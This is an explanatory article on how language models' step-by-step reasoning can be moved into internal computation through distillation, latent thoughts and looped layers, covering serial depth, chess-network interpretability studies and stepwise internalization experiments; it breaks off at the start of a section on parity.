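# Moving step-by-step reasoning inside the network: distilled chains of thought, latent thoughts and looped layers

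## Why language models write out their reasoning steps

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. On problems that take several steps, such as a long sum or a logic puzzle, these models often do much better when they write the steps down before they answer. Researchers call the written steps a *chain of thought*. A growing family of methods tries to keep the benefit without the writing by moving the steps into the network's internal computation. Researchers dispute whether the network then still works through each new problem internally or has learned quick rules that map a problem to a likely answer. Understanding the experiments on this question requires some idea of how a language model computes and why writing the steps down helped in the first place.

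### One forward pass

A language model works on *tokens*, chunks of text from a fixed vocabulary that are often a word or part of one. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) describes an example model with a vocabulary of 151,936 tokens and 28 layers. This model first turns each input token into a vector, a list of 2,048 numbers, and each layer in turn then updates these vectors. Nearly all leading models use the Transformer architecture, which *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced. In each Transformer layer, an attention step lets every position in the text collect information from itself and the positions before it, and a feed-forward step then computes on each position separately. Both steps add their result to the vector that was already there.

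The vector at one position after a given layer is a *hidden state*. After the last layer, the model uses the hidden state at the final position to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary, then picks one. This run from the input through all the layers to one output token is a *forward pass*. The model appends the new token to its input and starts another pass, repeating until it produces a token that marks the end.

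### Why one pass is not always enough

A pass does many computations in parallel, across all positions and all the numbers in each vector, but only a limited number in sequence. Layer 9 can use what layer 8 produced, but no layer can build on the result of layer 28, the last one. The number of computations that must happen one after another is called the *serial depth*. For a given input length, it is the same for easy and hard questions.

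Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure this by breaking a network down into elementary operations on at most two numbers each and counting the steps on the longest path from input to output. In a toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four units, and one output, the first layer multiplies and then applies a simple nonlinear function, which takes two steps. The second layer takes four steps because it multiplies, adds four numbers in two rounds of pairs, and applies the function again. The output takes three steps, one multiplication and two rounds of adding, so the total is nine. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the same method gives at most 4,490 steps for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The formula for the smallest is 4,370 + 8·log₂(*T*), where *T* is the number of tokens in the text, so doubling the length of the text adds only eight steps.

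These figures are upper limits set by the network's architecture. Many of the steps only add up long lists of numbers, so 4,490 steps of computation amount to fewer than 4,490 steps of reasoning.

A chain of thought gets round the limit because each written token starts another pass, which can read everything written so far. The token carries the top layer's result from one pass into the bottom layer of the next. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) stress in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that this is the only route from late layers back to early ones in a Transformer. Attention lets a later position use the hidden states of earlier positions, but only those from lower layers, so it adds no depth.

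A word problem from the early literature shows the difference. A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many are there now? To answer at once, a model has to pick out the three numbers, subtract 20 from 23, hold the 3 in a hidden state, and add 6 to it in a later layer, all in a single pass. If the subtraction finishes only near the last layer, no layers remain for the addition. In the published example, the direct answer was 27. With a chain of thought, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3, and the pass that produces the 3 only has to subtract. The 3 then becomes part of the input, and a later pass adds 6 to it and produces 9. Writing out the steps takes a few dozen extra passes.

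A large network has more than enough layers to do two operations in a row, so the 27 shows only that this model had not learned to solve the problem in one pass. For longer chains, there are proofs of a hard limit. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studies arithmetic expressions and systems of linear equations of growing size. It assumes a widely believed conjecture of complexity theory, that circuits of constant depth cannot solve everything that circuits of logarithmic depth can. Under that assumption, no Transformer with a fixed number of layers can answer such problems directly at every size, unless its width grows faster than any polynomial. But a Transformer with five layers and constant width can solve the arithmetic problems at any length if it writes out the steps. The paper attributes this to an "effective depth" that grows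 with the length of the written solution.

They also trained small models on these two tasks and two others, with a million examples per dataset. Three-layer models that wrote their steps were almost perfect. Models of three to five layers that had to answer directly mostly stayed below 60% accuracy.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves more generally that, with *T* written steps, a Transformer of constant depth can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can solve. All these theorems describe what some setting of the weights could compute as problems grow without bound. They don't show when a real model with dozens of layers runs out of depth on a real problem, or guarantee that training will find the right weights, so they don't rule out methods that try to do more of the reasoning inside the network.

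### From scratchpads to reasoning models

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) partly attributed large models' failures at long addition and at predicting a program's output to the single forward pass. They had models write intermediate results in a *scratchpad* before answering. To add 29 and 57, a model learned to write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then the answer, 86. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one improved steadily as they got larger. With four examples in the prompt, a model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets) evaluated polynomials correctly 8.8% of the time when it answered directly and 20.1% with a scratchpad. But with just 374 training tasks on real Python programs, direct prediction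 scored 10% and the scratchpad 5%.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that a big enough model needed no special training to reason step by step. The researchers put eight worked examples into the prompt, and the model imitated their format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%. The accuracy of the 8-billion-parameter version fell slightly, from 4.9% to 4.1%. Smaller models tended to write fluent steps that made no sense.

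Wei and colleagues also ran control experiments with LaMDA, another Google model. On the same problems, it scored 6.5% with ordinary prompts and 14.3% with a chain of thought. It scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots in place of the steps, and 6.1% when it gave the answer before the steps. The dots gave the model extra passes, but a dot carries no intermediate result from one pass to the next, so they did not lengthen the sequence of dependent computations. At least in these models, the improvement came from the content of the steps.

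Reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to write long chains of thought before they answer or act, have since become standard among the leading models. According to Korbak and colleagues, this training largely rewards the final result and does not grade the steps. The forward passes that produce the text do not seem to have become much deeper. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including its flagship Astra, is within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, which dates from 2023. This is the company's own claim about its systems, but if it is right, little of the progress in reasoning since then came from deeper passes.

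### What the text costs and what it offers

The model must run through all its layers for each token it writes, and these runs must happen one after another. In experiments by Feng and colleagues, the written solution to a system of five linear equations took roughly 500 tokens, while the answer alone takes a handful.

Text also carries much less information than a hidden state can hold. *Beyond tokens* (2026), which deals with communication between language models, estimates that one token can carry at most about 15 to 17 bits, the logarithm of the vocabulary size. A hidden state of 4,096 numbers at 32 bits each takes up 131,072 bits of storage, though a model may use only part of that. When the model picks one word, as *The Weight of Silence* (2026) points out, it discards whatever else the hidden state represented, such as several plausible next steps or uncertainty about which is right.

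Nye and colleagues noticed early that this narrowness has an advantage. Rounding each intermediate result to a definite token keeps small errors from accumulating, whereas a long computation on continuous numbers can drift.

People can also read the reasoning when it is written as text. Wei and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from LaMDA and found that 46% of the chains were almost correct, with a minor mistake such as a calculation error or one missing step, while the rest had serious errors of understanding. A wrong answer alone, such as "27", doesn't show which kind of error the model made. Developers can monitor the text for signs of misbehaviour, although a chain of thought is an incomplete record of what the network computed.

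### Moving the steps inside

Three families of methods are meant to keep the accuracy of written reasoning without generating the text. *Internalization* trains a model to solve problems with written steps, then removes the steps, often a few at a time, until the model answers directly. *Latent thoughts* are hidden states that the model feeds back to itself as input in place of written tokens. *Looped transformers* run the same block of layers several times before producing a token.

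Internalization adds no layers, so the whole computation must fit into the network's existing depth. Latent thoughts and loops do add serial depth, but no text records the added computation. Assuming that people cannot interpret the latent vectors, Brown-Cohen and colleagues find that the bound on unreadable depth grows in proportion to the number of latent thoughts.

### Reading and changing hidden states

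When a model no longer writes out its steps, researchers need other evidence of what it is doing. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some quantity from a hidden state. To find out whether a model works out the 3 in the apple problem, a researcher could run it on thousands of problems of the same form, record the hidden state at the end of each question after, say, layer 15, and train a probe to predict the result of the subtraction. If the probe succeeds on problems it has not seen, the hidden state contains the information needed to predict the result, but the model may not use it. The probe might also do the subtraction itself, since the hidden state may contain the 23 and the 20 as well. Researchers therefore keep probes simple and compare them with probes trained on the hidden states of an untrained network.

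A *causal intervention* changes something inside the computation and observes whether the answer changes. Suppose that a second cafeteria has 25 apples, uses 20 and buys 1, which leaves 6. A researcher copies a hidden state from this run into the run on the original problem. If the answer stays at 9, the copied state made no difference. If it becomes 6, the state already held a finished answer. If it becomes 11, the second cafeteria's difference of 5 has been added to the original purchase of 6, so the state must have carried an intermediate result that later layers used. Korbak and colleagues describe similar tests for written steps, which alter a chain of thought and check whether the final output changes. A low rate of change suggests that some of the text did not contribute to the answer. Interventions can mislead if the network keeps a second copy of the same information elsewhere, because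 changing one copy then has no effect. A state that the network would never produce on its own may also ruin the answer for reasons unrelated to the step being tested.

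## Learned shortcut, built-in algorithm or search at run time

The dispute over internalized reasoning is hard to follow without fixed definitions of what a model might be doing when it no longer writes out its steps.

An *amortized heuristic* is a quick mapping from problem to answer that a network learns in training. At answer time, the network applies it without producing the intermediate results that a written solution would contain. Some heuristics work well on new problems, but a *shortcut* gives right answers only on the training distribution, the range of problems the network met in training. It fails on other problems because it depends on a feature that only happened to accompany the right answer in training.

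A *built-in algorithm* is a general procedure that the layers carry out on each new input, with earlier layers computing intermediate results that later layers use. An *internal search* generates candidate answers inside the network, compares them and discards the worse ones before the network answers. Every internal search is a built-in algorithm, but some built-in algorithms, such as column-by-column addition, have no candidates to compare. Search usually also includes a heuristic to judge candidates that it cannot follow to the end. A single network can therefore fit several of these definitions at once.

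### Where "amortized inference" comes from

To amortize a cost is to spread a one-off expense over many later uses. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, applied the word to algorithms for reasoning about probabilities that do a lot of computation in advance so that they can answer a wide range of later questions quickly. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, claimed that people reason this way too. Theories at the time often described human reasoning as a general-purpose algorithm without memory, which would need as much work to answer a repeated question as a new one. Gershman and Goodman's counterexample is a picture that most people cannot make out at first but recognise instantly once they have seen that it shows a Dalmatian.

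In one experiment, 146 people judged whether officers in a small military hierarchy would defect to the enemy. An officer defects with probability 0.7 if the superior defects, and 0.3 if the superior stays loyal. One group answered a simple question before a harder one that contained it, and the other group answered them in the opposite order. When the simple question came first, people's answers to the two questions were weakly correlated (0.28). In the opposite order there was no significant correlation. A second experiment found that people also answered the harder question faster when they had already done part of it.

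These people reused a stored part and worked out the rest afresh, so amortization in the original sense mixed reuse with new computation. Machine learning has mostly used the word more narrowly, for a network that learns to map each input directly to an answer that would otherwise take an optimization run to find. Such a network's answers tend to be worse than those the full optimization would have found. Marino, Yue and Mandt (2018), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, call this shortfall the *amortization gap* and try to narrow it by letting the network refine its answer over several rounds.

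### A maze with a 64-step solution

For example, a model might receive a whole maze on a 32 by 32 grid (1,024 cells) and have to name the first step from the entrance. The shortest way out is 64 steps long.

The fastest method is a table of familiar mazes with the right first step stored beside each. The length of the route makes no difference, but the table only helps with mazes it contains, and the grid has 1,984 places where an inner wall could stand, which makes 2 to the power of 1,984 possible layouts (many with no way out). A heuristic, such as stepping towards the exit unless that corridor looks like a dead end, works on more mazes and is often right but sometimes wrong. If every training maze had its exit in the lower right corner, the network might learn to prefer right and down, and that shortcut would fail on mazes with the exit elsewhere.

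*Flood fill* works on any maze. It marks the exit, and in each round it marks every cell that connects to a marked one. In round 64 the mark reaches the entrance, and the cell it spread from is the first step towards the exit. Each round takes about 4,000 checks, four neighbours for each cell, but it needs the result of the round before, so a network that ran one round per layer would need 64 layers.

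*Path doubling* gets there in six rounds. Let Dₖ(a, b) be the length of the shortest route from cell a to cell b among routes of at most 2ᵏ steps, or infinity if there is none. The walls give D₀ directly: 1 for two connected neighbours, 0 from a cell to itself, infinity otherwise. Any route of at most 2ᵏ⁺¹ steps has a midpoint m that splits it into two halves of at most 2ᵏ steps each, so

Dₖ₊₁(a, b) = the minimum, over all cells m, of Dₖ(a, m) + Dₖ(m, b).

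The longest route covered doubles each round, from 1 step to 64 after six rounds. The first step then leads to whichever neighbour of the entrance lies 63 steps from the exit. Each round tries 1,024 midpoints for about a million pairs of cells, which takes roughly a billion sums, and the six rounds together take about 25,000 times as much work as flood fill. A doubling round is also deeper than a flood-fill round, because finding the smallest of 1,024 sums takes ten stages of pairwise comparison. If each operation takes at most two numbers, as in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' measure of serial depth, path doubling needs 66 operations in a row and flood fill needs 256.

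A network that solves long mazes in a few layers may therefore be using path doubling rather than a heuristic. Path doubling counts as a built-in algorithm because it is general and produces real intermediate results. Even a billion sums per round is a plausible amount of computation for a network, since one attention step over 1,024 positions, with 1,024 numbers at each, takes about a billion multiplications. This doesn't show that training would find such an arrangement.

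A network doing an internal search here would follow one corridor, abandon it at a dead end and try another, or follow several at once and keep the shortest. Textbooks also class flood fill as search, but it spreads distances from cell to cell without proposing and rejecting routes, so it falls outside the narrower definition used here.

### Two arguments about what training produces

The argument for amortization starts from what training rewards. Once the written steps are gone, it rewards only the outputs and not, for example, a correct subtraction in layer 12. But this does not favour heuristics either. A procedure that is right on every maze scores at least as well as a rule of thumb that is right on most, so the model could learn either one. And if training removes the steps a few at a time, the model has already practised producing the intermediate results.

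The next step in the argument is that depth is fixed, which is true of an ordinary transformer that answers directly but not of looped transformers or models that use latent thoughts.

The next premise is that long problems exceed the network's fixed depth. Path doubling is an objection to this premise because a problem with a 64-step written solution may have a parallel method that takes far fewer steps. For example, checking whether a row of 64 bits has an odd number of ones takes six rounds if the bits are repeatedly combined in pairs. Other problems seem to have no such parallel method. For those, the theorems of Feng and colleagues set a limit, but they don't establish whether a particular 64-step problem fits into 28 layers.

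If all three premises hold, the model must approximate, but it could still run a real procedure for as many steps as its layers allow and then use a heuristic to estimate the answer. A chess program does something similar when it looks some moves ahead and then estimates who is winning.

The opposing argument is that internalization moves the steps from the text into the layers. Its main premise is that repeated layers can apply one rule as often as a problem requires. Flood fill repeats a single small rule, so a looped transformer that has learned the rule needs only enough loops. In an ordinary transformer, each layer has its own weights and would have to learn the rule separately. However, the continuous states of looped models can drift. Training that always stops after 16 loops also rewards anything that gives the right answer at loop 16, which may not be a rule that still works at loop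 64.

The other premise is that a general rule is easier to learn than many individual cases. The rule is obviously easier to learn than a table of 2 to the power of 1,984 mazes, but a heuristic that solves most of the training mazes may be easier still. Once the model has learned that heuristic, it makes few errors to learn from, and none if the heuristic and the rule agree on every training maze.

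The two arguments are mostly about different networks, so someone could accept both. They would expect a fixed-depth model that no longer writes out its steps to use heuristics, and a looped model to use algorithms.

### Chess networks that play without search

Chess is a harder case than the maze because nobody knows a short procedure that finds the best move. Strong chess programs search instead. Stockfish, the leading one, explores many continuations and estimates the value of the resulting positions. A network that plays well in a single pass either has learned the results of such searches or does something similar internally.

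In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained Transformers to predict the chess engine Stockfish 16's estimate of the chance of winning, given only a position and a move. For the training data, they took the positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in each. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would take a single process about 8,864 days. To play, the trained network scores each legal move and picks the best. The largest version had 16 layers and 270 million parameters. On the website Lichess, it reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. It solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, while Stockfish, at the setting used to produce the training data, solved 99.8%. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine,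 has since produced networks of comparable size that play better.

Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions were in the training data, so the network cannot have been a lookup table. The researchers took its play as evidence that an approximate version of Stockfish's algorithm can be distilled into a Transformer. But a good heuristic would also generalise to new positions, and they did not look inside the network to see which it had learned. In a side experiment on small models with equal numbers of parameters, puzzle accuracy was 54.7% with 2 layers, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. If the layers were carrying out a search step by step, one might expect 32 to beat 16. But the deeper models also had narrower layers, so the result is only weak evidence against search.

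Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked inside the network that proposes moves in Leela. That network also learned from search. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that the move-choosing part of a newer Leela network learns to match how often a tree search visited each move, so it only imitates recorded searches. The network in the 2024 study has 15 layers and treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so researchers can examine the hidden state of a single square.

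The researchers chose 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker version failed. In one, White gives up a knight on g6 (1st move), a black pawn captures it (2nd move), and White's rook mates on h4 (3rd move). If the network looks ahead, something about h4 should influence its choice of the knight move. The researchers copied hidden states from a slightly altered board into the original run, one square at a time. When they did this in layer 10 on the square of the 3rd move, the average effect was equivalent to the probability of the correct first move dropping from 50% to 13%. For the most influential of the 61 squares not directly involved, the effect was equivalent to a drop from 50% to about 37%. A probe could also predict the square of the 3rd move with 92% accuracy, against 15% on an untrained copy of the network. The researchers also found a single attention head that often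 carries information from the 3rd move's square back to the 1st move's square. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting one of its attention weights to zero had an effect equivalent to a drop from 50% to 18%.

On these puzzles, the network computes a future move and uses it, which fits the definition of a built-in algorithm. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, and they chose positions where look-ahead was especially likely.

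Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended the analysis to the 5th and 7th moves. Traces of the 7th move were faint but stronger than in an untrained network. In 609 puzzles where Leela was about evenly split between two good lines of play, disturbing the 3rd-move square of one line often made it more likely to choose the first move of the other. This is what one would expect if the network weighs candidates against each other, and it is the closest any of these experiments comes to showing internal search. But some of the parts involved are specialised: one attention head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, another when it does not. Cruz writes that he cannot tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke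 Leela's layers down into simpler components and also report "parallel reasoning behavior", which they link to the design of the part that outputs the moves.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They read out the move that each layer would choose if it were the last, and collected 8,648 puzzles that some intermediate layer solved but the final output got wrong. The look-ahead that Jenner and colleagues described was present in these puzzles and still affected the odds of the correct move. But 87.3% of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and the last layers mostly replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers shifted the hidden states so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. The search that produces Leela's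 training data put 93.1% of its visits on the right move in these positions, so the training objective does not explain the errors. The most likely cause is a preference for safe play that helps the network in ordinary games, though the researchers could not describe exactly how the network implements it.

Another way to look for shortcuts is to test a network on unusual positions. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network on Ruoss and colleagues' data after removing positions that normally arise only when a pawn is promoted, such as boards with three white queens. On boards with such extra pieces, the network still made legal moves 97.2% of the time, so it had learned general rules for how the pieces move. Its strategy generalised less well. In a tournament against five weakened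 versions of Stockfish, it came third at standard chess, fifth when the back-row pieces started in shuffled positions, and last in a variant where White has 36 pawns and no king. Against Lichess players, it did about equally well at standard and shuffled chess, which the researchers suggest may be because people also rely on memorised openings. Its Lichess rating was only about 1,550, so stronger networks may adapt better.

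### Four predictions

If a network runs a built-in algorithm, its intermediate results should appear in the hidden states. In the maze, a probe should find which cells the flood has reached after each round or, for path doubling, the distances of up to 2, then 4, then 8 steps. A search should also leave traces of routes that the network later rejects. A pure heuristic needs no such intermediate results. Finding them with a probe is not conclusive, however, because the probe may have computed them itself, as in the apple problem.

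The intermediate results should also affect the answer predictably. If a researcher changes the stored distance from one junction so that the left-hand corridor seems shorter, a network that uses the distance should turn left. If the answer only gets worse, that is weaker evidence that the network uses the distance. However, a real intermediate result can influence the output and still be overridden by a heuristic in a later layer, as in the chess puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong.

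A network that runs an algorithm should do more work on harder mazes. Flood fill needs one more round for each extra step of the route, and path doubling needs one more each time the route doubles in length. A heuristic does the same work on every maze, and its errors should depend on how unfamiliar the maze is rather than how long the route is. Long routes are usually also rare in training, so a fair test has to vary length and familiarity separately. In a network with a fixed number of layers, researchers can only check how deep in the network the answer takes shape. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports something similar for a network that imitates human players of different strengths. At higher skill settings, deeper layers had more influence on moves that attack two pieces at once with a knight. But the setting changes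 the level of play, not the difficulty of the position. Leela's errors count against a link between depth and difficulty, because nearly a quarter of the puzzles that it solved in an intermediate layer and then got wrong were mates in two, which need very little look-ahead.

Finally, extra loops should help a looped model that has learned an algorithm. If it learned flood fill from mazes with routes of up to 16 steps, it should solve the 64-step maze when run for 64 loops, whereas a model that uses a heuristic should gain little. This test does not work on any of the chess networks, because their depth is fixed. Neither result is conclusive, because a model with an algorithm may fail if its states drift, and a model without one might succeed if each loop amounts to another guess. The evidence for an algorithm is stronger if the number of loops the model needs rises with the length of the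 route.

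## Training a model to drop its written steps

Written steps help a model during training by supplying intermediate results to imitate, and at answer time by giving later forward passes something to read. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) tried to keep the training benefit without writing the steps at answer time, an approach they called *implicit chain of thought*. Its accuracy is hard to interpret without comparing it with that of a model that learns to write out its steps and that of a *direct* model, which learns from questions and answers alone.

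### Copying a teacher's hidden states

Their method starts with a teacher, a model that has learned to write the steps. As the teacher writes, its hidden states form a grid with a row for each layer and a column for each token. The researchers took one state from each row along the diagonal, beginning with layer 1's state at the start of the chain, then layer 2's state a little further along, and so on up to the top layer. The early states depend on little besides the question, so they are easy to predict. The last state ideally holds everything the teacher needs to begin its answer. The diagonal worked better than other choices. On four-digit multiplication, it gave 100% accuracy on validation problems, while the column of states at the first token gave 29.9%.

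A student network with as many layers as the teacher learns to produce the answer from the chosen vectors, which replace its own hidden states just after the question. Because the teacher is not available at answer time, a separate emulator network learns to predict the vectors from the question alone, one at each of its layers, by minimising the squared distance to the teacher's vectors. Finally, the researchers connect the two networks, so that the student uses the emulator's predictions, and train them together on correct answers. This joint training does not require the predicted vectors to stay close to the teacher's.

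Word problems were difficult because many have more than one correct solution. If Asumi has 30 history books and 25 literature books, the teacher may write 30 + 25 or 25 + 30, and the two give different hidden states. An emulator that minimises squared distance would learn to predict their average, which matches neither. The researchers therefore had the emulator predict several candidate vectors with a probability for each, and tied each candidate to the token the teacher wrote at that point. This raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy on word problems from 11.2% to 20.2%.

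Because each candidate has a token attached, the researchers could also read the emulator's predictions as text. Before the joint training, the predictions looked much like the teacher's steps, and GPT-2 Medium got 9.4% of the word problems right. Afterward, the predictions were no longer interpretable, and accuracy was 21.9%. So most of the final accuracy came from a stage in which the network could depart from the steps it had copied.

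The researchers used two sizes of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019: Small, with 12 layers and 117 million parameters, and Medium, with 24 layers. They trained on 808,000 multiplication problems and on 378,000 GSM8K-style word problems, most of which GPT-4 wrote. On four-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small scored 29% as a direct model and 97% with the new method. On five digits, Small reached only 10% with the new method, while Medium rose from 2% to 96%. On GSM8K, Medium scored 22%, compared with 17% for the direct model and 44% for the model that wrote its steps. Because Medium could do five digits and Small could not, the researchers suggested that the method needs enough layers for the calculation.

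### Removing the steps a few tokens at a time

That suggestion did not last long. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, got the same 12-layer model to 95% on five digits and 99% on nine, with a much simpler method that has no teacher or emulator. *Stepwise Internalization* is ordinary fine-tuning on a text that keeps getting shorter. Call the question *x*, the tokens of the written steps *z*₁ to *z*ₘ, and the answer *y*. The model first learns to write the whole solution, by minimising

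−log P(*y*, *z*₁, …, *z*ₘ | *x*).

At training step *t*, the researchers delete the first *s*(*t*) tokens of the steps, and the loss becomes

−log P(*y*, *z*₁₊ₛ₍ₜ₎, …, *z*ₘ | *x*).

Once *s*(*t*) reaches *m*, only the answer remains. The schedule is linear:

*s*(*t*) = ⌊Δ · *t* / *T*⌋,

where *T* is the number of training steps in one run through the data (an epoch) and Δ is the number of tokens to remove per epoch. The brackets round down to a whole number. In most experiments Δ was 8. A nine-digit multiplication has about 246 tokens of written steps, so removing them all takes about 31 epochs.

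In the paper's example, long multiplication splits 12 × 34 into 12 × 4 + 12 × 30 = 48 + 360 = 408. The model reads and writes every number with its last digit first, because carries run in that direction, so it writes 48 as 8 4, 360 as 0 6 3, and the answer, 408, as 8 0 4.

| Stage | Question | Steps still written | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 8 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 1 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 4 + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
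| 2 | 2 1 × 4 3 | + 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 3 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 0 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 4 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 6 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 5 | 2 1 × 4 3 | 3 | 8 0 4 |
| 6 | 2 1 × 4 3 | (none) | 8 0 4 |

From stage 2 on, the 48 no longer appears in the text, but the model still needs it for the final sum. At stage 6 the model has to produce the 8 straight after the question, then the 0 (4 + 6 makes 10, carry 1), then the 4.

Each deletion changed the loss abruptly, and training often collapsed. To prevent this, the researchers reset the optimizer, which keeps running estimates of how large recent gradients were, each time they removed another token. They also removed a random number of extra tokens, a method they call *removal smoothing*. The total number removed is *s*(*t*) + *o*, where *o* is a non-negative integer with probability proportional to exp(−λ*o*). With λ = 4, *o* is zero 98% of the time. In the other 2%, the model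 practices at a later stage, which makes the next deletion less disruptive.

Even that 2% mattered. On seven-digit multiplication, accuracy dropped to zero at one point with both safeguards in place, but then recovered. When either smoothing or the resets were left out, it never recovered. Removing 16 tokens per epoch also failed, and removing tokens from the end of the steps worked much worse than removing them from the beginning. The researchers suspect that the network can spread the work of the early tokens over all the positions of the question, while the last tokens depend on everything before them and only a few positions are available to take over their work. The outcome also depended on the random seed, as one of two nine-digit runs with otherwise identical settings produced a model that solved the task and the other produced one that failed.

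| Task | Model | Direct | Steps removed | Steps written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| 5-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 1% | 95% | 100% |
| 7-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 95% | 100% |
| 9-digit multiplication | GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K | GPT-2 Medium | 17% | 35% | 44% |
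| GSM8K | Phi-3 (3.8 billion parameters) | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K | Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

On nine-digit problems, the final model was 11 times as fast as one that writes its steps. Mistral's 51% on GSM8K was higher than the 44% GPT-4 scored when prompted for the answer alone. However, GPT-4 had not been fine-tuned on the task, and it scored 91% when it could write out its steps.

### Where removal loses accuracy

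Models lost far more accuracy on GSM8K than on nine-digit multiplication when they stopped writing steps, even though GSM8K solutions are about a tenth as long. One likely reason is the length of the answer. A nine-digit multiplication has an 18-digit product, which the model writes one digit at a time, so it runs 18 forward passes even without written steps, and each pass can build on the ones before. The answer to a GSM8K problem is usually a single token, so the whole calculation must fit into one pass. Multiplication also follows the same procedure every time, while a word problem requires the model to work out what to add or multiply. The experiments don't separate these explanations.

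The larger models kept less of the accuracy they had gained from written steps. Written steps raised GPT-2 Medium's accuracy from 17% to 44%, and it kept 18 of those 27 points after the steps were removed. Mistral kept 13 of 30 points, and Phi-3 kept 3 of 46. Size itself may not be the cause, because the researchers stopped every run after 200 epochs or 24 hours on one graphics processor, and a larger model gets through less training in that time. More compute might change the result, but the table doesn't show that the method scales. *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?* (2024) later used probes to look for the missing steps inside the Mistral model.

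GPT-2 Small could not drop all of its written steps when multiplying 11-digit numbers. A version from partway through training, which still wrote some steps, got over 70% of the answers right at four times the speed of full written reasoning.

### Why training on answers alone gets stuck

A model trained directly on answers and a model trained to drop its written steps end up with the same architecture and the same task. If the second scores 99% and the first 0%, the network can represent a solution that direct training fails to find. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, using the smallest case they could find, four-digit multiplication with a two-layer network. They trained both versions from scratch on the same 80,800 problems. The version whose steps were gradually removed got every test problem right. The direct version got about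 1% right, and neither 60 epochs of training nor a 12-layer network helped.

The direct model was not hopeless at the level of single digits, since it got about 81% of them right. Its trouble lay in the middle of the product. If the two numbers have digits *a*₀, *a*₁, … and *b*₀, *b*₁, …, counted from the right, then digit *k* of the product comes from the sum

*s*ₖ = the sum of all *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ with *i* + *j* = *k*,

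plus the carry from the digit before. The digit is the remainder after dividing this total by 10, and the new carry is the rest. For 12 × 34, *s*₀ = 2 × 4 = 8, *s*₁ = 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, and *s*₂ = 1 × 3 = 3, which with the carry gives the digits 8, 0 and 4. In a four-digit problem, the first digit of the answer depends on one product of two digits, but the fourth depends on ten.

With direct training, the model learned the first two digits and the last one almost at once, then the third, but it never learned the other four. All the remaining error, and therefore all the training signal, then came from those middle digits, yet the loss stopped falling. Bai and colleagues conclude that the model had settled into a local optimum, a state that no small change to the weights improves, without learning to combine the distant digits it needed.

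They tested this by training the direct model to predict the running total *s*ₖ plus carry from its hidden states as it wrote each digit, alongside the usual loss. The two-layer network reached 99% accuracy with no written steps at any stage. So it had lacked a training target for the intermediate result. Gradually removing written steps is one way to supply such targets, and as long as written solutions exist, nobody has to work out which hidden quantity to supervise.

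Including easier problems in training can apparently serve the same purpose as intermediate steps. Deng and colleagues note that MathGLM, a model with two billion parameters, reached 90% accuracy on five-digit multiplication without written steps after training on a mixture of shorter and longer problems. They also note that another group taught GPT-2 Small to multiply numbers of up to 14 digits by mixing problem sizes.

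### A proof for parity

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* that gradually removing the written steps works for a problem on which direct training must fail. The input is a row of *n* bits, each +1 or −1, and the answer is the product of *k* of them. The network isn't told which *k* bits count and has to learn this from examples.

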